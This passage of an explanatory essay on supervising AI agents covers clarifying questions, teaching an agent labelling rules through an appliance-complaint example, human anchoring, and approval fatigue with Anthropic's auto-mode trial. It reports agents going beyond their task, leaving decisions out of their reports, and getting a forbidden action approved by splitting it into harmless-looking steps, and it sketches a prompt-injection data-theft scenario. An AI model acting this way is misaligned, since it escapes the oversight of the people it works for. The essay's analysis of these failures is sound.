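Studies with real people are scarcer and smaller. In *Curiosity by Design* (Darji and Lutellier, 2025), student research assistants compared questions from a small model trained to ask for clarification with questions from the same model without that training. They preferred the trained model's questions for precision and focus in 68% of 100 cases. But another AI model had written the requests, so the students were not waiting for help with their own work. The study shows that people can tell a sharper question from a vaguer one, but it does not show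 how often they would want to be asked.

### How rarely language models ask

Language models have tended to guess what a person meant rather than ask. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) gave models conversations between people and compared the models' next replies with the people's. The models' replies were on average 77.5% less likely to contain "grounding acts", such as clarifying questions, which people use to check that they understand each other.

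*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined logs of real conversations with chatbots. Users sought or offered clarification in 6% of their turns, and the chatbots did so in 2%. This gap is weaker evidence than it seems because it compares users with assistants. In a separate set of conversations, people playing the assistant also clarified in only 2% of turns. The two sets also involved different tasks, which makes them hard to compare directly.

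A clearer difference was that the chatbots gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. A chatbot can avoid asking by covering several readings in one long reply, which does little harm because the user can skip the parts that don't apply. An agent that has to book one flight can't do this. Misunderstandings also tended to continue. In one set of logs, the chance that a user's turn corrected or restated something was 12% at the start, but 30% if the turn before it had also done so. Some of that rise may reflect harder requests.

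Shaikh and colleagues then built RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening requests from these logs. The models they tested, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, correctly handled 96% of the requests that needed no question, but only 2% of those where they should have clarified or followed up. The benchmark probably exaggerates the problem. Its labels are based on predictions of how the user would continue, and some requests labeled as needing a question, such as "What causes tailbone pain?", have a useful general answer.

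Newer models still ask too little, at least about software. When Fang and colleagues let models at a low reasoning setting choose between asking and writing code, GPT-5.5 asked 15% of the key questions, Grok 4.5 asked 16% and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 32%. The SWE-Clar agents, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, ran at their highest settings with explicit instructions to clarify, and still failed to uncover many requirements. These tests measure different things from the chat logs, so comparing them doesn't show whether models have improved. Field data on how often Claude Code stops to ask are a better guide to ordinary use.

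### Confident and wrong

The ask-or-act rule depends on the agent's own estimate of p. If the true chance that the firm wants near misses is 30% but the agent puts it at 1%, it calculates an expected loss of 0.01 × 300 = 3 minutes. That is less than the 10 minutes a question would take, so it goes ahead without asking. If it never considers near misses, it doesn't make the calculation. The agent is therefore least likely to ask about the mistakes that most need a question, and making the clerk easier to reach would hardly help.

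Coding agents make many choices without mentioning them. Fang and colleagues gave Claude Code 40 small programming tasks. A separate model reviewed each request and the resulting changes without seeing the agent's report. Together, the report and the review identified 262 decisions, of which 116 (44%) appeared only in the review. A model rather than a developer picked these out, and many may have been harmless, but a person who relied on the agent's report would not have known to question them.

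In one demonstration, a developer asked an agent to add support for Brotli, a compression format, to the Python library Requests. The agent reported that Brotli was now included when available. It did not mention that this required version 1.25 or later of another package, while Requests still accepted version 1.21.1. Someone with an older version could read in the documentation that Brotli worked and find that it didn't. The developer might have preferred to require the newer version or display a warning, but couldn't tell from the agent's report that there was a choice to make.

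Stating assumptions isn't enough to solve this problem, because an agent can state only the assumptions it has noticed. Checking for disagreement between several attempts has a similar limit. ClarifyGPT, an earlier method, generates several programs from one request and asks a question if they behave differently. This can reveal uncertainty, but if every attempt interprets "safety problem" as "injury", the results will agree and the system won't ask.

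CONTRA does better because it drafts questions before deciding whether any are necessary, then constructs two different answers whether or not the model is uncertain. After about four rounds of drafting, it had found most of the benchmark's key questions with every model, including those that rarely asked questions on their own. So the models could often produce the right question but failed to detect that it was needed. The drafting also produced many useless questions, and after filtering and a limit of five per task, CONTRA asked only 38% of the key ones.

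Even this method fails if the draft leaves out the right question. A supplier might have told the firm that one batch of toasters has a bad thermostat, so that a complaint about burnt toast is a warning of fire. An agent that reads "burnt toast" as a complaint about quality has no reason to ask about thermostats, and a second model with the same documents probably wouldn't ask either, so someone at the firm has to tell the agent about the defect.

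## Teaching the system how to read evidence

The clerk could tell the agent about the bad thermostats in one message, but she knows many similar things and may not think of them until a complaint reminds her. She can teach them to the agent by working through real cases. She labels some examples, writes down the criteria behind her labels, checks how the agent applies them to other complaints, and corrects its mistakes. She then saves the result as a standing instruction, a written rule or example that the agent applies to all later cases without asking her again.

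A small set of human labels can support a much larger classification task. For *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026), two experts labelled 120 emails in which members of the Apache Software Foundation discussed how its software projects were doing. Before GPT-4o applied the same six categories to 3,149 messages, the researchers tightened the definitions, spelled out their boundaries and added examples of what did not count. The model then made nearly 19,000 separate decisions.

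### Two rounds with the complaints

The clerk starts with 40 of last month's complaints. Safety reports are rare, so she picks half at random and half from complaints that contain words such as "burn", "smoke" or "loose". She labels each one "safety" or "not safety" and notes her reason, without seeing how the agent would read it. She labels the loose kettle handle "safety" because this customer caught the kettle but the next one may not. She then writes a first rule from her notes: "Flag any complaint in which a product did harm or could have."

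She and the agent then separately label another 100 complaints, and she looks at where they differ. The agent flagged a complaint about a steam iron that nearly ruined a wedding dress, because the rule didn't say the harm had to be to a person. It also passed over an unsigned complaint about a toaster fire because it found no supporting repair record. She limits the rule to harm to people and adds that a detailed account counts even if nobody signed it, and that a missing repair record is no reason to doubt a fire, because people throw burned toasters away.

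In the second round, they label 100 new complaints. The agent now flags a toaster fire and ignores a scorched tablecloth. One customer's complaint about burnt toast reminds the clerk of the supplier's warning, so she adds a rule for toasters from the faulty batch. She also reads three complaints about kettle lids that pop open during pouring. In the first round, she had labelled a similar complaint "not safety" because she considered it an annoyance. Seeing three together makes her think about the danger from steam, so she changes her earlier label and adds the lids to her examples.

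She has now read 240 complaints. At 30 seconds each, that takes two hours, while reading a single day's complaints would take nearly 17. The saved instruction contains the rule, her reasons, and a few examples each of complaints that fit the rule and complaints that don't.

### Standards that change with the examples

The clerk's second thoughts about the lids are an example of criteria drift, in which a person's standards change because they have seen more of the system's outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues introduced the term in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) after watching nine professionals use EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks on a language model's answers. The model had to pick out well-known people and organizations from 100 tweets. Participants graded some answers as good or bad, and EvalGen chose the checks that best matched their grades.

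Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad answer, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants began by rejecting any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided that most of the items being proper nouns was enough. Another noticed that some answers contained "#Nike" and others just "Nike", and had to work out which was acceptable. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said. Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade answers, but need to grade answers to find their criteria.

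This was a small study of one task, with no comparison group. It shows that criteria drift happens, but not how common it is or whether it improves people's standards. The clerk's change of mind about the lids seems like an improvement, since she noticed a danger she had overlooked. The move from "all" to "most" proper nouns is harder to judge. Those participants may have realized their first rule was too strict, or they may have lowered their standards to fit what the model could do.

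*Steering Semantic Data Processing With DocWrangler* (2025) found similar changes in people analysing collections of documents. DocWrangler lets users attach notes to a model's outputs, then suggests changes to the instructions based on those notes. One of the ten participants, a doctor, repeatedly saw "back pain" in a list of patients' symptoms, went back to the transcripts, and added a note explaining the difference between acute and chronic pain. Another asked whether patients trusted their doctors, found that the model had answered "true" every time, and switched to a five-point scale. Shreya Shankar worked on both tools, so this is not fully independent confirmation. All ten participants also wrote instructions without reading the documents first, which is risky because they formed their first impressions from the model's output.

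In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) tested more formally how consistently people judge the same work. They had 63 researchers rate the same human-written research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, along with AI-generated ideas. The two ratings agreed only moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings. The average rose by 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, which could easily be due to chance. The relative importance they gave to qualities such as originality and clarity stayed stable.

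Zhang and colleagues also tuned an AI system to the first set of ratings and had it choose ideas for the second round. Its apparent improvement disappeared once they adjusted for the shift in each person's rating of the unchanged idea. So a system that fits a person's answers on one day may not fit their judgment very well.

Despite the title, these results are better evidence of inconsistency than of drift in any one direction. If the clerk has changed her mind about popping lids, she should change the rule, but if she would label the same complaint differently on a Monday and a Friday, a new rule based on Friday's label won't help. She can check which is happening by relabelling 20 old complaints without looking at her earlier answers. Changes that all go the same way on one kind of complaint suggest drift, while changes in both directions suggest that she needs a clearer boundary or a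 colleague's opinion. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends keeping the old and new versions of an uncertain label, with the reason for the change, which would make these patterns easier to spot.

### When the agent and the person disagree

A disagreement may have a cause other than the rule, so rewriting the rule each time may not fix it. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) proposes a way to find the cause. Tai and Li developed it for codebooks, the written definitions that social scientists use to sort texts into categories, but it suits the complaints equally well.

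| Source of the disagreement | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The model misapplied a clear rule | The rule covers loose handles, but the agent passes one over | Improve the agent and leave the rule alone |
| The person's label was wrong | The clerk skimmed a long complaint and missed a burn near the end | Correct the label |
| The written rule is unclear or inconsistent | "Harm" could include damage to a dress | Clarify the rule |
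| The rule would need a new decision of substance | Nobody has decided whether a strange smell from a new heater is a safety problem | Ask someone with the authority to decide |

Tai and Li examine five to ten documents for each major pattern of errors, and revise the codebook only if the same flaw in its wording explains most of those errors. They then test the revision on documents not used to write it. They tried this on two published codebooks, one for political violence in Pakistan and one for how politicians claim credit for the outcomes of European summits. The revisions reduced the targeted errors in both. Some revisions helped both models tested, Llama and Gemma, while others had effects specific to one model. The firm may therefore need to retest a working rule when it changes its agent's model.

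The credit-claiming codebook also shows how much a written rule can leave out. Its original coders, who had trained together over several rounds, scored 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Independent coders who had only the published text scored about 0.43. The original team had probably settled many hard cases in conversation and never written the answers down. An agent that knows only the written rule is in the same position as the independent coders.

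Some of this work can be automated. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026), a language model revises a set of criteria by comparing comments generated from them with an expert's own comments. It has to tell whether a criterion is too broad, missing, redundant or unclear about when it applies. But the expert's comments are essential. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), an editing model used no human labels and clarified the criteria on which five AI judges disagreed most. The judges then agreed with each other more often, but they did not agree with people more often.

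Even when a rule is clear, a model may not use it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 health conversations by reversing the criterion for judging each answer while keeping the conversation and answer the same. A model following the criterion should have reversed its verdict every time, but Gemma did so in only 16.8% of cases and LLaMA in 32.2%. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty, since another small model wrote them and the researchers only spot-checked them. Stronger models may also do better. The clerk can run the same test on 20 complaints by temporarily telling the agent to flag only those that do *not* involve safety. If the agent flags nearly the same complaints as before, it isn't using her rule.

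### Why the person should judge first

Criteria drift is a reason for the clerk to look at many cases before settling on a rule. But if she sees the agent's reading of each complaint first, she may anchor on it, giving it too much weight because she saw it first.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how AI suggestions affect people's labels in a study of 410 online workers. The main experiment used 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19. Five people labelled each excerpt by theme, either unaided or with suggestions from GPT-4. The labels chosen by at least three of the five had a 40% overlap with GPT-4's when people worked unaided, and 81–87% when they saw suggestions, depending on how the screen displayed them. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference. The suggestions didn't save time,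 although people who received them also had to answer an extra question about the suggestions' quality.

The suggestions changed what the data seemed to show. Without suggestions, the workers applied the label "basing decisions on data" to four excerpts, making it the rarest personal motive for vaccination. With suggestions, they applied it to 19, and it tied for second most common.

They also made GPT-4 look far more accurate. Its average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although GPT-4's own labels were the same in both comparisons. If the clerk builds her test set by reviewing the agent's flags, she will partly be comparing the agent with itself.

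These were crowdworkers doing a subjective task on which unaided people often disagreed, and some of them may have changed their labels because GPT-4's output was reasonable. Experts have more knowledge, but AI output influences them too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Overall, they became more accurate. But in about 7% of the aided judgments, an expert who had been right alone went wrong after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI. "Right" here meant being on the correct side of 25%, the threshold for a type of DNA test.

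One common measure of this influence is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

An expert who first says 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate these weights and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's first estimate. The AI's influence grew when experts had limited time. Time pressure also made the errors from harmful reversals larger, though the reversals were no more frequent.

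The 7% figure is a share of all aided judgments, including the many in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The rate must be higher among cases where the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong. But some of the reversals would probably have happened without any advice, since people often give different answers when they judge the same thing twice, as the researchers rating ideas did. Nobody repeated the task without the AI, so the number is unknown. Giving the advice a weight of about one half isn't necessarily a mistake either, since averaging two independent estimates is often sensible.

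A simple precaution is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists who examined X-rays of dogs. Those who answered first took no longer, and they agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed their answers after seeing the AI's, so they rejected some good advice along with the bad.

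Answering before consulting the AI doesn't always improve people's answers. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 70 clinicians worked through written medical cases. They scored an average of 85% when they could use the AI from the start and 82% when they consulted it after answering, a difference that could be due to chance. With conventional resources alone, they scored 75%. The clinicians' diagnoses also influenced the AI, even though it was instructed to analyse each case independently. In a sample of cases, the AI's own list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% of the time when it hadn't.

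For a diagnosis, the aim is to get the right answer from whoever has it. When the clerk teaches the agent what the firm means by "safety problem", the agent has to learn her judgment, so keeping that judgment independent matters more. She reads the complaint and records her label before she sees the agent's, and the agent shouldn't see hers before it answers. Her criteria can still develop. If she changes her mind, she keeps the first label beside the new one, so that she can later tell whether she learned something from the complaint or just deferred to the agent.

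### Looking for what the agent missed

Once the agent is using the rule, the clerk can read the complaints it flags to see how many are correct, but this won't show her how many safety reports it misses. Suppose it flags 60 complaints in a day and she agrees with 57. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 95%. But if it has also left out the 40 near misses, it has found only 57 of the day's 97 safety reports. Its recall, the share of real cases that it finds, is 59%. To discover this, she has to read complaints the agent didn't flag.

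The gap can be just as wide in practice. When Tai and Li had Llama classify news reports from Pakistan, 85% of the reports it labelled as government attacks on civilians had that label in the reference data, but it found only 46% of all the reports with that label.

To estimate the misses, the clerk has to read a random sample of *unflagged* complaints. Suppose she reads 150 and finds no safety reports. If the true miss rate among unflagged complaints is p, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)^150. She can find the largest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with her result by setting this chance to 5%:

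(1 − p)^150 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/150) ≈ 0.0198

The 95% upper bound is therefore about 2%, using the shortcut of dividing 3 by the sample size (3/150). Nearly all of the 2,000 complaints go unflagged, so a 2% rate would still mean about 40 misses a day. At that rate, the agent could be overlooking every near miss, and the clerk would still have about a 5% chance of drawing a sample with none in it.

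To get the bound down to 0.5%, or about ten misses a day, she would have to read 600 complaints and find no misses, which takes five hours. She could read 30 a day over several weeks, as long as the rule, the agent and the mix of complaints stay much the same. If she changes the rule partway through, she has to start counting again, because the earlier complaints show how well the old rule worked.

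The calculation also assumes that she recognizes every miss she reads. If she notices only 80% of them, the upper bound after 150 complaints rises from 2% to about 2.5%. If she notices them all and finds one, the bound is about 3.1%, but that complaint may be more useful to her than the statistic because it shows what kind of report the agent overlooks.

She can find misses faster by searching the unflagged pile for words such as "smoke", or by planting known examples. But these methods reveal only the kinds of mistake she has already thought of, and she can't use them to estimate the overall miss rate. A random sample can turn up a type of danger that nobody at the firm has considered.

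### Saving instructions for later

The idea of saving instructions for reuse is older than language models. In the 2000s, Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman described "delegation interfaces" that let people instruct a machine much as they would a capable subordinate. In their Playbook system, which borrows the idea of named plays from team sports, a person supervising several uncrewed vehicles can call a play and leave the details to the system, or specify some of the steps herself. She can assign a routine job in a word or two and give as much detail as needed for an unusual one.

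The clerk could turn her thermostat rule into a play called "batch watch". When a supplier reports a defect, she would enter the product, the serial numbers and the warning sign, such as burnt toast. The agent would then flag matching complaints and search the repair records for similar faults. She would work out the procedure only once, and each use would apply only to the products she named.

Coding agents often get their standing instructions from a text file in the project's folder, commonly called AGENTS.md. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how an OpenAI team used such files while building a software product with Codex, the company's coding agent. Over five months, the agents wrote all the code, about a million lines, while the engineers concentrated on recording their preferences where the agents would find them. If the team agreed on a design in a chat, for example,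 the agents had no access to it until somebody added it to the project's files.

At first the team put everything into one large instruction file. This left less room for the task, and the agents missed important constraints or followed the wrong ones. Outdated rules also piled up, and nobody could easily check which ones still held. The team replaced the file with one of about 100 lines that works like a table of contents and points to more detailed documents. Automatic checks now confirm that these documents are up to date and correctly linked, and an agent regularly looks for passages that no longer match the code and proposes corrections.

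When a written rule wasn't enough, the engineers turned it into a program that automatically enforces standards for things such as naming and file size. The programs' error messages include instructions for the agent on how to fix the problem. The engineers had been spending every Friday cleaning up poor code. They replaced this with a short list of principles and background agents that look for violations and propose repairs. A person can review most of these repairs in under a minute.

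Lopopolo gives a company's account of its own product, without a controlled comparison of long and short instruction files. He also warns that the results depend on this project's structure and tools, and that the team doesn't yet know how the code will hold up over several years. But the distinction between rules for a program and rules for a model is useful elsewhere. The appliance firm can use ordinary software to flag every complaint with a serial number from the faulty batch, with a check that works the same way every time. Deciding whether a wobbling handle could cause a scald takes judgment, so the agent needs a written rule and examples.

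### When to reopen a rule

A system following a standing instruction repeats the mistakes of the instruction's author as reliably as her good judgment. Some rules are too broad from the start. Suppose 30 complaints a day mention burnt toast, but only two involve toasters from the faulty batch. If the clerk forgets to limit the rule to that batch, the safety team will get 28 false alarms a day and may stop taking toaster complaints seriously. Overly broad permissions for an agent can cause more direct damage.

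Other rules start out right and become wrong later. Once the firm has replaced all the faulty toasters, the thermostat rule is no longer needed. If the supplier then finds the same fault in a second batch, the rule will be too narrow. The clerk can guard against both problems by recording why she made the rule and when it should end, for example "until the recall closes". Otherwise, a colleague who finds the rule a year later won't know whether it is safe to delete.

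Rules can also conflict. The clerk has told the agent to take detailed unsigned complaints seriously, but the marketing department may have told it to ignore unsigned complaints because competitors post fake ones. Each instruction suits its purpose, but when a detailed unsigned complaint reports a fire, the agent has to choose between them and may do so without telling anyone. The firm could decide in advance that safety rules take priority, and have the agent ask whenever two safety rules conflict.

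Someone also has to decide whose judgment the rules should reflect. GCDI's *Human in the Loop*, an essay on a university blog, recommends "interpretive checkpoints" where people from different disciplines review an AI system's results for meaning as well as accuracy. The essay argues for the idea but doesn't test it. At the appliance firm, though, a lawyer, an engineer and a clerk could easily label the same 20 complaints differently, and it would be better to find that out before the agent applies one person's view to 2,000 complaints a day.

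A fixed review date will catch some outdated rules, but the clerk should also reopen a rule when something relevant changes, such as a new product, a recall or a new model behind the agent. A sudden rise or fall in the number of flags is also a reason to check, as is a run of corrections to the same rule. One odd complaint usually doesn't justify rewriting a rule, since the agent may have misapplied it. A missed fire is serious enough to investigate at once, even if the clerk then leaves the wording alone.

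Correcting the rule changes only how the agent reads later complaints. If the agent has been leaving out 40 near misses a day for ten days, the safety team hasn't heard about 400 near misses that customers reported. The clerk needs to know when the faulty rule took effect so she can have the agent reread the complaints received since then.

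## Why repeated approval requests stop working

Suppose the firm is satisfied with the agent's rule but worried about what the agent might do with its access to customer records. It makes the agent ask the clerk for approval before running any command. She gets 200 requests a day, nearly all to search the repair records or update a complaint's status. One afternoon, the 163rd request is to send the names and addresses of 300 customers to an outside repair contractor. The clerk would refuse if she noticed, but the request looks like the 162 before it, so she approves it.

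This is approval fatigue. The clerk may be tired, but she could also be clicking for several other reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Causes of inattentive approval

People respond less to something the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review, cites an experiment in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) reports that in brain scans, the response to a security warning had already weakened by the second showing and kept weakening with each repetition. It also reports that attention recovers after a break. Someone who handles repeated approval requests may therefore stop taking in the text long before they are tired.

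Even if she looks at every request, she may miss a bad one because bad ones are so rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which people missed targets four times as often when 1% of the bags contained one as when half did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners are prone to this too. One explanation is that people get used to answering "nothing there" and answer too soon. Another is that their minds drift. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) consider this the main cause, based on an experiment with 60 people reported in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Reading a command is different from searching a picture, but one bad request in 200 is 0.5%, half the lower rate in the baggage task.

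Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, can affect even the first request. The clerk knows that the agent chose this action, and if its choices have been good so far, she has a reason to trust this one. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers in which those who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review. Automation bias would produce this pattern, but a survey can't show whether the greater autonomy or the lighter review came first.

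Sometimes the request doesn't contain the information needed to judge it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial use show only the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains, so reading the command more carefully would not reveal what it does. The missing information may also be in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and the file name both look fine, so a user who sees only this request has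 no reason to refuse.

Finally, people want to get on with their work. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* explained why clinicians dismiss alerts that appear when they open a patient's chart: "I intend to view their chart with a very specific goal". In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a software practitioner complained that an agent defeats the point of being faster if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Approving is the quickest way to restart the work, while refusing may require an explanation and lead to another request.

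Clinicians may override alerts because they have too much to process or because they have seen the same alert too often. Researchers studying clinical alarms have tried for years to separate these causes, but it is hard in practice. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations. A later review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, cites a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them, and reported a greater loss of vigilance, than nurses who received fewer than 10. But nurses who receive more alerts may also have sicker patients and less time for each, so the count alone doesn't identify the cause.

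Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to be enough to keep people attentive. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

### The 1,053-person trial

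The largest direct test of approval fatigue among people using AI agents comes from Anthropic, which published it in August 2026 when it announced that an automated check would replace most permission requests in Claude Code by default. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew the researchers were evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which did not run in either case.

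The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Auto mode uses a separate model to examine each proposed action and is meant to stop those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
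| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so adding their review after the automated check would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers also got worse as the session went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This decline is consistent with habituation, but repetition within the session explains only a small part of the failure. If the testers had kept up their early rate, they would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143 and still missed about 874. Most of the misses therefore need another explanation, such as habits formed in earlier work, trust in the agent or indifference to the outcome.

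Part of the decline may also be an artefact. Anthropic did not report how many testers saw the dangerous command late, or whether its position was random. If people who click quickly get through more prompts, the group that saw the command late would contain more testers who were already careless.

### How far the result carries

The testers had no stake in the files the dangerous command would have damaged, and they may have assumed that the environment was safe. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 82% said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. People working on their own projects would therefore probably catch more than 13.6%, although the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have raised the figure.

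The trial also compares auto mode with typical clicking rather than careful review. People can do much better in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions, such as booking a ride or deleting a file. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to allow or deny every action blocked about 60% of those seven. They read only a few requests, written in plain language, and more than a third of the requests went beyond the task. The clerk has none of these advantages, but her firm could give her some of them.

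Anthropic also did not report how many safe commands each side blocked in the trial, only how many dangerous ones it caught. By that measure, a check that blocked everything would score 100%. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error on tasks that did not state the limits of the user's permission. Claude Code's check approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions and blocked 19 of 52 allowed ones. The checks in two rival products approved 80% and 93% of their own agents' out-of-scope actions.

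Most of those actions were misunderstandings rather than obvious dangers. In one case, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files, and it proposed deleting a colleague's files as well. Of 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so the check had no stated rule to apply. Anthropic's trial didn't cover mistakes of this kind, which seem to trouble users more than risky commands do. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they intervened because an agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command. Auto mode would not help the clerk with her 40 near misses either, since leaving out a complaint is not a dangerous command.

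Anthropic sells Claude Code and used the trial to justify changing it, so an outside replication would be useful. Its evidence from real projects is consistent with the trial's result but weaker. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and a model graded the harm.

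The software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog the day after the announcement that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but that it still missed 11% of the commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that the agent reads. He imagined a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some "model files" with a tool that steals data, and doubted that any version of auto mode could prevent this. He preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. If the complaints agent can't send anything outside the firm, it can't leak the customers' addresses, even if the clerk approves its requests carelessly.

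### What a 97% approval rate shows

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. The trial supports Anthropic's inference that many of them click by reflex, but the approval rate alone does not. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 requests deserve refusal. A perfect reviewer would approve 97%, but so would someone who refused 30 at random without reading any, and that person would catch only about one of the bad requests. If only five in 1,000 deserved refusal, a 97% approval rate would mean that people were refusing at least 25 sound requests. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which requests are bad, as the researchers did in the trial.

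People can also approve an out-of-scope action because they like it. Among Yan's participants who decided on each action individually, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. They evidently read the requests and judged some of the extra actions useful.

Self-reports are better evidence of inattention, though people may overstate how careful they are. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was nearly as high, at 61%, among developers who carefully checked most or all of the agent's code.

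### How users avoid the prompts

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reports that commercial agents often make people choose between answering repeated approval prompts and relying on an automated reviewer they can barely control. Many users have instead found ways to switch the prompts off.

Claude Code users can write allow-rules that approve certain commands in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created at least one for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A narrow rule, such as one that lets the agent run a project's tests, can be sensible, but many rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can also delete files. It is unclear whether these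 are percentages of all active command-line users or only of those with rules. Even if they are only of those with rules, about a quarter of command-line users had a rule that allowed almost anything.

Users can also turn off the checks, and 25% of interactive sessions started with them off. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point either turned off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a sandbox that isolates the agent's tools as a safer way to avoid prompts, but each new capability needs its own configuration.

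Nurses have reacted to alarms in much the same way. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found that 30 of 48 studies of alerts reported mainly negative effects, and that staff sometimes ignored or disabled alarms because so many had exhausted them.

Switching off approval can lead to damaged files. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of 290 reports of agents damaging files involved users who had approved everything in advance. These reports show that a system with too many prompts can end up with no review, though not how often sessions approved in advance go wrong, since people rarely report the ones that go well.

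Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. If the clerk clicks "don't ask again" after 162 harmless searches, she may trust the agent with searches, or she may only want the prompts to stop. Anthropic's auto mode doesn't apply allow-rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, so that old rules don't bypass the new check.

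### Changing the prompts

Yan's experiment suggests that asking for approval less often doesn't automatically make people pay more attention to each request. One group had to allow or deny each of the 18 actions. For a second group, a model allowed eight of them automatically and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. A third group set its own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and then received about 11 requests.

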